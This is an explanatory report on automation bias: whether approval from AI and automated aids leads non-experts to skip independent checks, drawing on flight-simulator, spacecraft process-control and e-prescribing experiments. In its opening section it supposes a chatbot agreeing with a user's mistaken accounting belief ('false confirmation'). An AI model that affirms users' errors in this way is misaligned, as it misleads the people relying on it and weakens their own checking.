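# Does AI approval make non-experts less likely to seek independent verification?

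## What counts as AI approval and as an independent check

People ask AI systems to check their work before they submit it, publish it or act on it. Accepting the AI's verdict saves time and the verdict is often right, but a person who accepts it may skip a check that would have caught a mistake. Researchers first studied this trade-off in aircraft cockpits, and later in hospitals, programming and everyday chatbot use. The trade-off is greatest for people who lack the training to judge the work themselves, because they have the most to gain from help but are least able to tell when it is wrong.

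For example, a sports club's volunteer treasurer who has never studied bookkeeping might have to file the club's annual accounts, and paste the spreadsheet into a chatbot to ask whether it is correct. The chatbot replies that the totals balance and the accounts look ready to file. The treasurer can then file them, or first add up the bank statements by hand, compare the figures with last year's, or ask a club member who works as an accountant.

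The chatbot's reply is an example of *AI approval*, a signal from an AI that an answer, product or action is acceptable. The treasurer's other options are all forms of *independent verification*, a check that does not rely on the AI's own output. Reading raw data, consulting a reference, running a test and asking an expert all qualify, but asking the same chatbot whether it is sure does not. A test that the chatbot wrote is a doubtful case, because it may repeat a misunderstanding in the work.

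In this report, a *non-expert* is someone who lacks the training to judge the matter unaided. The term includes both medical students reading a prescription and lay people asking a chatbot about a rash. The students know far more, so results from one group may not hold for the other.

### Three forms of approval

The treasurer received an explicit verdict, the plainest form of approval. Explicit verdicts also include a green tick beside a finished form and a coding assistant's statement that a program is secure. A verdict can be about the person's work or the AI's own.

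Approval can also take the form of agreement. Suppose the treasurer had written, "I've counted the grant as this year's income, which is right, isn't it?" and the chatbot had agreed. The treasurer would then hold that belief more firmly. If the belief was mistaken, this is *false confirmation*, in which an AI agrees with a person's mistake and so strengthens it. The wording of the question may have prompted the agreement, in which case the agreement adds little evidence, though it looks like a second opinion to the treasurer.

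Silence counts as approval when people expect a system to warn them of problems. If accounting software that normally highlights duplicate payments highlights nothing, it is natural to conclude that there are none. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of collision warnings for pilots, treats silence and alarm as the two responses of an alerting system, which can err through misses or false alerts. The balance between these errors depends on the alarm's threshold. A system with a high threshold rarely sounds an alarm, so its silence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, and users seldom know where the threshold is set.

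Advice supplies an answer or a next step ("enter the grant under deferred income"), while approval signals that an existing answer is good enough. The two can overlap, since a confident recommendation can also suggest that no further checking is necessary. Many experiments on automated aids test advice, or advice and approval together, so their results apply to approval only to the extent that people treat a recommendation as approval.

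### Terms from the cockpit

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. The term comes from aviation research. *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in highly automated cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, applied it to the errors that follow when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Counting these errors can miss most of the times someone did not search, because a person who has stopped searching makes no mistake as long as the automation is right.

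The errors come in two kinds. A *commission error* is following wrong automated advice, as when the chatbot recommends booking the grant to the wrong year and the treasurer does so. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when the software does not flag a duplicate payment and the treasurer misses it too.

*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its known error rate and the stakes warrant. Using the term therefore requires first judging how much checking would have been enough.

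The best-known early evidence comes from twelve airline crews in a NASA flight simulator. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, gave each crew a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, examined how the crews handled a simulated engine fire on the last flight. Three of the four crews with the most automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with one of the four with paper. Crews with more automated checklists also discussed fewer items of information, so the study measured information gathering as well as the final error. Later writers usually quote the result as 75% against 25%, which obscures the fact that each percentage is based on only four crews, and all the crews were professionals.

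A wrong action doesn't show whether the person checked first. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people follow a machine's cue, or the absence of one, without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the cue anyway. Only the weak form is a failure to check, since in the strong form the person has already checked. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available and the error did not stem from an unreasonable workload. A treasurer who relied on a chatbot and filed wrong accounts, with no bank statements to consult, would not meet their definition.

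### How studies measure checking

The most direct measure is *information sampling*, the share of the information needed to verify a verdict that a person opens before deciding. An experimenter can place each reading or document behind its own button and log the clicks. Even someone who opens everything may not check well, because people sometimes open information that contradicts the AI and fail to take it in, a pattern known as looking without seeing.

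When the task is less tightly controlled, researchers count lookups, such as visits to a drug reference or web searches. A lookup shows that the person consulted a source other than the AI, but not always that they were checking its verdict. Asking someone for a second opinion is another sign of checking, and perhaps the most useful one for non-experts, but a study can record this only if participants have someone to ask, and in many laboratory tasks they work alone at a screen.

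Studies can easily record how long a person takes, but someone who finishes sooner with an AI may have checked less or may have had less to write. Time is better evidence of checking when a study measures only the time between the AI's verdict and the person's decision.

Another measure is acceptance of wrong advice, in which the experimenter plants an error in the AI's output and counts how many people follow it. This measures harm well but doesn't reliably show whether people checked less. An experiment by Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, shows why. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulation, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressing buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The instructions warned that the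 aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

That rate of commission errors is high, but it has no unaided baseline because, as Skitka points out, a student without an aid cannot follow its bad advice. Every instrument was on the same screen, and the experiment recorded which buttons students pressed but not where they looked. A student who pressed the wrong button may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and still believed the aid. Skitka treats these as competing explanations.

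The number of people who accept a wrong AI answer doesn't show whether AI reduced checking. Suppose 100 novices answer a question without AI, and ten of them look something up. Another 100 answer it after a chatbot gives them a wrong answer; sixty accept that answer, and again ten look something up. The chatbot has led many people to the same mistake, but it has not reduced checking, which was already rare without it. Counting errors can also miss a real drop in checking. If the chatbot had been right, all 100 could have accepted its answer without looking anything up, and there would have been no errors to count.

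### Less than before, or less than they should?

Whether people check less than they would without the AI is a causal question. Answering it requires a comparison group without the AI, or at least without its approval, and a measure of checking that works in both groups. Judging whether people check less than they should requires a standard that accounts for how often the AI errs, how much harm an error does and what a check can achieve. A study can answer one of these questions without answering the other.

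Unlike commission errors, omission errors can be compared between people with and without an aid, because an unaided person can miss the same event. In the flight simulation, the aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Skitka counted missed events rather than how often students checked the gauges, but both groups had the same gauges, so the most likely explanation is that the aided students were watching less closely.

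The aided students were not necessarily watching too little. Over all 100 events, they responded correctly to 88.67 on average, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. If every event matters equally, relying on the aid was worthwhile, though it left room for improvement. If the six unannounced events had been engine fires, relying on it would have been a terrible choice. The experiment didn't specify how much each event mattered, so it provides fairly good evidence that the aid reduced watching but doesn't by itself establish how much the students should have watched.

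People can also miss the standard by checking too much. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err discount its advice even where it outperforms human judgement. Such people check more than is worthwhile, so a standard has to weigh the time and effort that checking takes.

### When a check is worth its cost

For a person who weighs costs, the rule is to check when

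q × e × L > c

where q is the perceived chance that the work is faulty, e is the *catch rate* (the chance that a check, once made, reveals an error that is there), L is the loss avoided by finding the error in time, and c is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the expected saving from a check. The rule assumes that a fault, once found, can be put right before it does harm, and that the check raises no false alarms.

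In the treasurer example, using invented numbers, correcting faulty accounts after they go out would take 20 hours, so L is 1,200 minutes. The treasurer puts the chance of a fault at 20% before consulting the chatbot and at 5% after it approves the accounts. A novice's check takes 30 minutes and finds one fault in five, while an accountant in the same position needs 10 minutes and finds four in five.

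| | Catch rate (e) | Cost (c) | Expected saving before approval (q = 20%) | Expected saving after approval (q = 5%) | Checks after approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer (novice) | 0.2 | 30 min | 48 min | 12 min | No |
| Accountant (expert) | 0.8 | 10 min | 192 min | 48 min | Yes |

Approval cuts the value of a check to a quarter for both of them, but only the treasurer's check stops being worth making. The treasurer breaks even at a 12.5% chance of a fault, and the accountant at about 1%. Neither has made an error of reasoning. Approval can therefore stop novices from checking even when they have no bias, because their checks were barely worth making before the approval.

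Whether skipping the check is also wise depends on how far the approval should have lowered the treasurer's estimate of the chance of a fault. If the chatbot clears every sound set of accounts, it must catch about 79% of the faulty ones to justify a fall from 20% to 5%. But catching about 43% is enough to bring the chance of a fault down to the treasurer's break-even point, so a fairly mediocre reviewer can give a novice good reason not to check. If the chatbot instead clears whatever anyone pastes into it, the chance of a fault is still 20%, and the treasurer has skipped a check worth 48 minutes to save 30. That is complacency if the treasurer had reason to know how little the approval meant. An observer couldn't tell the two cases apart, because the treasurer sends the accounts off unchecked in both.

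The example also suggests that novices might benefit from having someone more skilled do the check. If the treasurer could hand the accounts to somebody with the accountant's catch rate, and this still took 30 minutes, the check would be worth 48 minutes even after approval, so the rule would favour making it. Simply telling someone to be careful changes none of the four quantities unless it alters what they believe or how well they check.

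Competing explanations of automation bias emphasise different terms of the rule. Jovchevski and colleagues describe one account in which people overtrust the machine, so their q is too low, and another in which they try to save mental effort, so c weighs heavily. The flight simulation does not fit easily with a simple version of the overtrust account. Students using the aid estimated on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they missed far more of the unannounced events than the unaided group did. However, they gave these estimates after the session and may have trusted the aid more while using it. Experiments that vary how much effort checking takes test the effort account more directly.

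The accountant's row in the table also does not mean that expertise protects people in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a finding from cockpit research that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. An expert who could check quickly and effectively may still not do so. The rule describes what a person would do after weighing whether a check is worthwhile, and real people may not act that way.

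## Process control: trained students and a fault-diagnosis aid

All the gauges in Skitka's flight simulation were always visible, so the researchers could not tell who had looked at them. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology hid the instruments in their simulation, AutoCAMS. The operator has to click on an instrument to see its reading, which disappears after ten seconds, and the computer logs every click. The log lets researchers distinguish people who never checked the aid's diagnosis from people who checked it and accepted it anyway.

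The operator supervises a spacecraft's life-support system, which normally keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits automatically. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails. A red alarm then comes on, and the operator has to work out which part is at fault and order the right repair from a menu. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator keeps the affected system stable by hand. The alarm turns green if the repair was right; otherwise it stays red, and the operator has to continue by hand and try again. Throughout, the operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random.

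An automated aid sounds an alarm and diagnoses the fault. The operator can accept the diagnosis at once or first check it against the tank levels, flow rates and history graphs. A diagnosis is advice, but an operator who only has to confirm it will probably treat it much like an explicit verdict. The absence of an alarm can also serve as approval.

The participants were engineering students who had never used the simulation. They spent at least four hours learning to find faults by hand before using the aid, so they could usually find faults without it. They were non-experts only in a loose sense, and were better equipped to check advice than most people who consult an AI.

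### How many readings are enough?

A count of clicks is hard to interpret without a standard. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, set one by working out in advance which readings an operator must see to be sure of each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and moderately difficult ones required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two interventions, because two faults could look alike until the operator changed something and watched the system respond.

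The sampling score is the share of these necessary steps that a student completed between the alarm and the first repair order. A student who opened three of four necessary readings would score 75%. Manzey and colleagues also kept a longer list of *relevant* readings, including some that were useful but not essential.

The score compares each student's checking with a complete check, and the researchers calculated it only for students who had an aid. It can show whether people with an aid check everything they need to, and whether their checking changes with the difficulty of the check or their experience of the aid, but not how much less they check than they would without one.

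A complete check is also a demanding standard. A wrong repair in AutoCAMS leads only to some extra manual work and a second attempt, so students who checked incompletely were not necessarily complacent, although the experimenters warned them to check.

### Watching for silence and checking a diagnosis

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether people check more after they have seen the aid fail. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. All the students learned that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half, the aid then worked perfectly through ten practice faults. For the other half, it stayed silent during two of the ten, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. In the test, the aid diagnosed eleven faults correctly, stayed silent during two and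 misdiagnosed the last.

The students who had experienced silent failures monitored the system more closely when nothing seemed wrong. In the two minutes before a fault, they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the group that had only received a warning. This also helped them catch faults. The first time the aid stayed silent in the test, 80% of the warned students missed the fault until the system had reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures before. The second time, the gap had almost closed (22% compared with 18%), most likely because the warned students had now experienced a silent failure too.

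The lesson did not carry over to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with nearly equal proportions in each group. By then even the warned students had been through two silent failures in the test, so they had reason to think the aid could miss a fault, but they apparently did not conclude that it could also misname one. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of their own in which wrong diagnoses during training made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely between alarms.

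Trust this specific is reasonable if the two functions fail independently, but risky if one weakness affects both. A user is unlikely to know which is true.

Students who checked more were also more likely to catch the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught it had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. This correlation may reflect other differences between the students, but the log from the final fault supports the interpretation that checking helped. About 80% of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least one relevant reading for that fault. The other 20%, only three or four people, had opened everything they needed and followed it anyway.

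### A wrong diagnosis after eighteen right ones

In the next experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 students for a day, and all passed a test on finding and managing the faults. On the second day, 14 worked unaided throughout, and the other 42 were split equally among three aids. The simplest aid only named the fault, the next also listed the steps to take, and the most automated one carried out those steps once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Over two hours, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the nineteenth. The experimenters had described it as highly but not perfectly reliable and had warned the students to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

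The students mostly did check. While the aid was right, they completed an average of 93.5% of the necessary steps, and this figure did not fall significantly over time. They did open fewer of the relevant readings, which Manzey and colleagues interpret as learning to check efficiently. That seems fair, since the students could do without the readings they dropped. A researcher who had counted only total clicks would have reported a steady decline in checking, even though the students were still completing almost as many of the necessary steps.

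Students checked harder faults less completely. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for the intermediate ones and 91.1% for the hardest. We would expect this if people weigh the effort of a check against its value, because the hardest faults took the most work to verify. The drop is small, but these students had been told to check, and people without such instructions might skip more steps.

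The drop was largest for students with the most automated aid. On the hardest faults they completed significantly fewer steps than the other two groups, and most of them skipped the interventions rather than the readings. They were the only group that never had to operate the controls after accepting a diagnosis, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that this habit of not intervening carried over to their checking. These students also ordered repairs faster, after an average of about 21 seconds versus 28 in the other aided groups. The time difference is weaker evidence, because they could confirm a repair directly while the others had to choose it from a menu.

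When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it: six with the simplest aid, seven with the middle one and five with the most automated. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so most of the 18 would probably have avoided the mistake without an aid.

Students still did better overall with the aid. On the other 18 faults, aided students were right almost every time, while unaided students were right about 91% of the time. Across all 19 faults, an unaided student would make about 1.7 wrong diagnoses and an aided student about 0.4. At these rates, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before students did better without it, assuming they kept checking in the same way and every wrong diagnosis did equal harm.

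### Looking without seeing

Students completed over 90% of the necessary steps, yet 43% of them followed a diagnosis that the readings plainly contradicted. Skipped steps explain no more than seven of these 18 errors, because the other 11 students had opened everything they needed. On average, the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened a significantly smaller share of the necessary readings than those who rejected it.

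The two groups did differ in how long they spent on each reading, but only when the aid was wrong. The students who caught the error then spent much longer on each reading than they had during the earlier faults, when the aid was right. Those who missed it kept to their usual pace, as if the readings were what they expected.

This makes it unlikely that most of them noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid over the instruments, since someone weighing conflicting evidence would normally pause. They also don't seem to have forgotten how to interpret the readings, because when they lost the aid for the last part of the session, they diagnosed faults by hand as accurately as they had at the start. Manzey and colleagues conclude that these students kept up the routine of checking but no longer paid attention to what they opened. They compare this *looking without seeing* to inattentional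 blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. They also cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at an indicator and were still wrong about which mode their flight management system was in, so the problem may not be confined to novices.

Timing alone can't show whether looking longer helped students notice contradictions, because noticing one would also make a student slow down to think about it. The timing shows that 11 students opened contradictory readings and did not react to them, but it doesn't show what they saw.

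A second experiment therefore asked people what they had seen. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) first reported it in *Misuse of automation*. The participants were 88 engineering students, all using the most automated aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings compared with each other. The researchers could then check these answers against the log.

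Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis:

| What the log and the answers showed | Students |
|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all, but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Had opened them all and knew that they contradicted the aid | 1 |

Three of the four students who could not report the readings correctly said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which is what they would have seen if the aid had been right. The flow had been much lower. The student who knew about the contradiction could give no clear reason for following the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

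These answers are more direct evidence of looking without seeing than the timing is, though memory is an imperfect guide to attention. Contradictions are memorable, so students who noticed this one would probably recall the readings better. Those who had just accepted the diagnosis might also have reconstructed a reading to match it. The answers are good evidence that a trained person can open the right information and fail to take it in, but the category contains only four people, too few to estimate how often this happens.

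The four students also fall between the two forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. They consulted the contrary evidence, which rules out the weak form, but did not know what it showed, which rules out the strong form. Only one student in the experiment clearly showed the strong form.

### What a single failure changes

The second experiment mainly tested how experience with the aid affects checking. Manzey and colleagues randomly divided the 88 students into four groups of 22. Before the final wrong diagnosis, two groups saw five correct ones and the other two saw twenty. Within each pair, one group also saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

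Seeing that early failure made students much less likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis. Only two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (about 20%). The students who had seen a failure also checked more. In the longer sessions, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, while the others opened 92.0%. The students who had not seen a failure therefore left out about three times as many of the necessary readings (8.0% compared with 2.6%).

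This is the strongest causal evidence about checking in these experiments, because participants were randomly assigned to see the aid fail early or not, and the researchers measured checking as well as errors. However, it concerns the effect of seeing an aid fail rather than the effect of having one.

A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five did so after twenty. Among the students who had never seen a failure, there were fewer errors after the longer run (three of 22) than after the shorter one (six of 22). The researchers had expected the opposite, but with groups this small the difference may be due to chance.

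Manzey and colleagues explain the results with two feedback loops. In the first, each correct diagnosis raises people's trust in the aid, and people who trust it more put less effort into checking it. Checking less does no harm as long as the aid keeps being right, so the habit grows stronger. In the second loop, a failure lowers trust and makes people check more. The researchers expected the second loop to be much stronger than the first.

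The evidence for the second loop is good, but the evidence that the first one affects checking is weak. Trust rose as the aid proved reliable, but the share of necessary readings that students opened did not fall significantly over time in either of the 2012 experiments. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, checking was far from complete, but it did not decline over the first nine faults either. Students there seem to have checked too little from the start, before the aid had much of a record. The first loop may still operate over months of use, which a two-hour session can't show.

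Students' trust ratings also did not track their checking after a failure. One wrong diagnosis at the start lowered the ratings sharply, and they took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover, but checking stayed almost complete throughout. Reichenbach and colleagues infer that a failure affects people's behavior for longer than it affects the trust they report. If they are right, asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor way to find out whether they check it.

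The second loop can only work if people find out that the aid was wrong. In AutoCAMS, a student who orders the wrong repair finds out quickly because the alarm stays red. Many failures outside the laboratory are harder to see. The treasurer whose chatbot approves faulty accounts may not learn of the error for a year, if ever, and would meanwhile count the episode as another success for the chatbot.

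### What carries over to other people

The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis varied widely between the experiments:

| Experiment | Aided students | Readings opened while the aid was right | Followed the final wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 60% of relevant readings | 74% | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 93.5% of necessary steps | 43% | 11 of 18 |
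| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 92.0% or 97.4% of necessary readings, without or with an early failure | 12.5% | 5 of 11 |

The figures for readings opened are not directly comparable, because a student can skip a relevant reading and still verify the diagnosis. The difference in errors is harder to dismiss, and training probably accounts for some of it. In the second 2012 experiment, students had to pass a 45-minute practical test on a separate day before they could take part, which would have screened out the weakest. But the type of aid and the students' experience of failures also differed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. No single percentage from these experiments should be quoted as the rate at which people accept wrong diagnoses.

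The groups were also small, with 11 to 22 students in most comparisons, and each student's result on the final wrong diagnosis comes from a single event. The findings of "no significant difference", such as those for the type of aid and the length of the correct run, therefore do not rule out effects large enough to matter in practice.

All of the students had hours of training, were explicitly warned to check, and knew which readings to open. Lay people who ask a chatbot a question often have none of these advantages. They may not know what evidence would contradict the answer or where to find it, so checking takes more effort and is less likely to succeed. But they won't necessarily do worse, because someone with a single question and plenty of time is under less pressure than the students, who were handling several tasks at once. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a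 review of earlier studies, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

The same review concludes that automation bias affects both naive and expert participants and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. In the Berlin experiments, some students likewise followed wrong diagnoses despite a clear warning, but Manzey worked on both the review and the experiments, so this is not independent confirmation. The experiments also suggest that the bias can be reduced even if it can't be fully prevented, since one early failure of the aid reduced it considerably.

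A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how often complete checks exposed the wrong diagnosis. In the first 2012 experiment, 24 aided students rejected it, and 11 followed it after opening everything they needed. Even if all 24 had checked completely, only 24 of 35 complete checks (69%) would have caught the error. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students (93%) found the fault. The samples are small, and diagnosing a fault from scratch is not quite the same task as verifying someone else's diagnosis. In the second experiment, the upper limit is 94%, so an aid does not necessarily make checks less effective. But the first result suggests that approval can reduce both how much people check and how often their checks catch errors, and a log of opened readings measures only how much they check.

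## Prescribing: medical students and medication alerts

The AutoCAMS logs show how thoroughly students checked an aid's diagnoses, but not how much they would have checked without it. An experiment on prescribing comes closer to measuring this, because medical students could open the same drug reference whether or not they had warning software, and a log recorded which pages they opened.

Prescribing software checks each order against a set of rules. *The impact of patient information on prescribing errors* explains that some rules concern the order itself, such as a dose limit. Others compare the drug with information about the patient, including other medicines, allergies, kidney function and pregnancy. If a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner, the software might warn that the combination can cause serious bleeding. The doctor then cancels the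 order or overrides the warning.

If no rule applies, the order goes through without an alert. The doctor sees the same screen whether the order is safe, nobody wrote a rule for that combination, the patient's record leaves out an allergy, the hospital has turned off that kind of warning, or the software has broken down. Most orders trigger no alert, so it is natural for doctors to take its absence to mean that the software has checked the order and found it safe. *Deciding with the machine*, an article about nursing, gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's decline because "the system did not flag anything".

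Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026), in *When Silence Signals Safety*, argue that AI could strengthen this habit. Some newer systems warn only about orders that seem risky. Because these systems rarely interrupt, they seem selective, and people find the absence of a warning more reassuring. The editorial contains no data, but the experiment with medical students tested a simpler version of this idea.

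### Nine patients, each with one dangerous order

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, recruited 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. Most had probably studied safe prescribing, and they would soon be junior doctors, but more than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. Just seven had any training in electronic prescribing. They were non-experts, but knew much more about medicines than a lay person.

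Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients. For each patient, the student read a short history and a list of three or eight medicines, and had to order all of them except any they believed to be a mistake. Exactly one medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of these nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

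For three of the patients, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine and gave no other warnings. For another three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and wrongly warned against a safe one. For the remaining three, the researchers switched the software off, told the students it was off and advised them to use the drug reference. The researchers randomly matched patients to software conditions for each student, so differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the results.

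The reference was the *Australian Medicines Handbook*, which students could open from the ordering screen. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the reference and believe it if the two disagreed. They did not explain which kinds of error the software could detect, so when no alert appeared, the students could not know which errors it had checked for.

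| Software | Ordered the dangerous medicine (omission error) | Left out the safe medicine (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The error names can be confusing here, because a student commits an omission error by ordering a medicine and a commission error by leaving one out. Students without the software sometimes left out a safe medicine too, so these commission errors have an unaided baseline, unlike those in Skitka's flight simulation.

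The students missed about half of the dangerous orders on their own, and correct warnings prevented most of these mistakes. When the software failed to warn them of the danger, the share they missed was 28.7 percentage points higher than without the software. Lyell and colleagues write this as "28.7% more", but the relative increase is about 58%. Neither longer lists of medicines nor interrupting students with another task while they read the reference made the effect larger.

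Whether the software helps overall depends on how often it is right. At these error rates, students would miss fewer dangerous orders with the software than without it if it caught more than about 41% of them. If it also gave a false warning for every danger it missed, as in the experiment, and both kinds of error were equally harmful, it would have to catch about two-thirds. These figures assume that students would respond the same way however accurate the software was. Real systems seem accurate enough to help, since *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites earlier reviews that found electronic ordering with decision support reduces prescribing errors in hospitals.

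### How often students opened the reference

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed the log from the same experiment to find out whether students checked less, which the error rates alone don't show. They excluded the scenarios with interruptions, which left six per student and 240 for each software condition. For each remaining scenario, they determined whether the student had opened the reference page for the relevant medicine.

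| Medicine and what the software did | Students opened its reference page |
|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine, software switched off | 47.1% |
| Dangerous medicine, correct warning | 44.2% |
| Dangerous medicine, no warning | 15.4% |
| Safe medicine, false warning | 48.9% |

When the software was on but gave no warning about the dangerous medicine, students looked up the medicine only a third as often as when the software was off. The researchers controlled what the software did, and every student worked under all three conditions, so the faulty software caused the drop. This is direct evidence that non-experts make fewer independent checks when a system they expect to warn them does not.

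It is less clear that silence alone was responsible. Whenever the software missed the dangerous medicine, it also warned against a safe one. A student who had just dealt with that warning might have assumed the patient's only problem was solved, especially after several patients with exactly one problem each. The experiment never tested software that was switched on but completely silent, which is how approval usually looks in practice. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of missing and false warnings.

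The advice to use the reference when the software was off may also have increased lookups in that condition. But the students were also told to double-check the software, so the advice is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Reading times suggest that correct software reduced checking too. In scenarios where students opened the reference, they spent about 34% of their time reading it when the software was off, 27% when it was wrong and 18% when it was correct. Yet they looked up the dangerous medicine about as often with a correct warning as with no software. The most likely explanation is that they spent less time on the medicines the software had not flagged, but this is an inference because the reading times cover all the medicines together. If it is right, the students saved time without any harm, because the unflagged medicines were safe.

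Students looked up the medicine about three times as often after a false warning as they did when the system wrongly gave no warning. A warning is an objection to an order, so it is the opposite of approval. It also included a link to the reference, which made checking easier. Even so, students left out the safe medicine in about 65% of the false-warning scenarios, which could deprive a real patient of necessary treatment. These commission errors show that students followed bad advice, but only the missing warnings are evidence about the effect of approval.

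The students were not necessarily complacent. The software was wrong in half of the scenarios in which it was on, but the researchers had described it as highly accurate, so students who believed them had some reason to trust it when it gave no alert. Mistakes also had no consequences for the students or for any patient. But the reference was easy to open, and the students were told to treat each patient as real. It would be harder to defend a doctor who skipped such an easy check on an unfamiliar drug.

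### Did fewer lookups cause the errors?

Students who looked up the dangerous medicine were less likely to order it:

| Software | Ordered it after looking it up | Ordered it without looking it up |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| On, but gave no warning | 45.9% | 82.8% |

Unlike the software's effect on lookups, this is only a correlation, because the students chose what to look up. A student who already suspects a drug is more likely both to look it up and to reject it, and careful students may do both more often. Lyell and colleagues consider it "very likely" that reduced checking caused some of the errors. That seems reasonable, since the reference contained the information needed to catch each one, but the size of the effect is uncertain. For patients with short lists and no software, the difference between students who looked up the medicine and those who didn't was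 not statistically significant.

Even if the link is entirely causal, fewer lookups probably explain less than half of the harm. In these scenarios, students ordered the dangerous medicine 47% of the time with the software off and 77% of the time when it was silent. If lookups had fallen to 15.4% but students had otherwise made errors at the unaided rates in the table, they would have ordered the dangerous medicine about 54% of the time, so the drop in lookups would account for about 7 of the 30 percentage points. Using the error rates under silent software instead gives about 12 points. Both figures are rough, because students who look things up may differ from those who don't.

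Much of the remaining increase came from students who never opened the page. Without software, these students avoided the dangerous medicine 42.5% of the time, presumably because they knew about the danger or worked it out from the patient's history. When the software was silent, they avoided it only 17.2% of the time. Part of this difference may arise because silence also discouraged lookups by students who needed the reference. But silence probably made students think less about the medicine as well as look it up less. Recalling what one knows about a drug is also a check independent of the software, and it doesn't appear in a log of lookups.

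When the software gave no alert, 46% of the students who looked up the dangerous medicine still ordered it. Lyell and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing, the pattern that Manzey and colleagues found in AutoCAMS. However, 35% of students made the same mistake with the software switched off, when the lack of an alert could not have reassured them. Many of these errors probably happened because it is hard to find the relevant warning in a page of drug information and apply it to a patient. The gap between 35% and 46% could also be due to chance, because students looked up the dangerous medicine only 37 times when the software gave no alert.

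At most about 65% of the students who opened the reference caught the danger because of it, and the true share is probably lower, since some of those who rejected the medicine would have done so anyway. Getting more students to open the reference would help, but many would still miss the danger unless the page made it easier to find.

### Pharmacists and working clinics

More recent studies have tested AI tools with qualified staff. None repeats the student experiment, but they give some idea of how far its results might extend.

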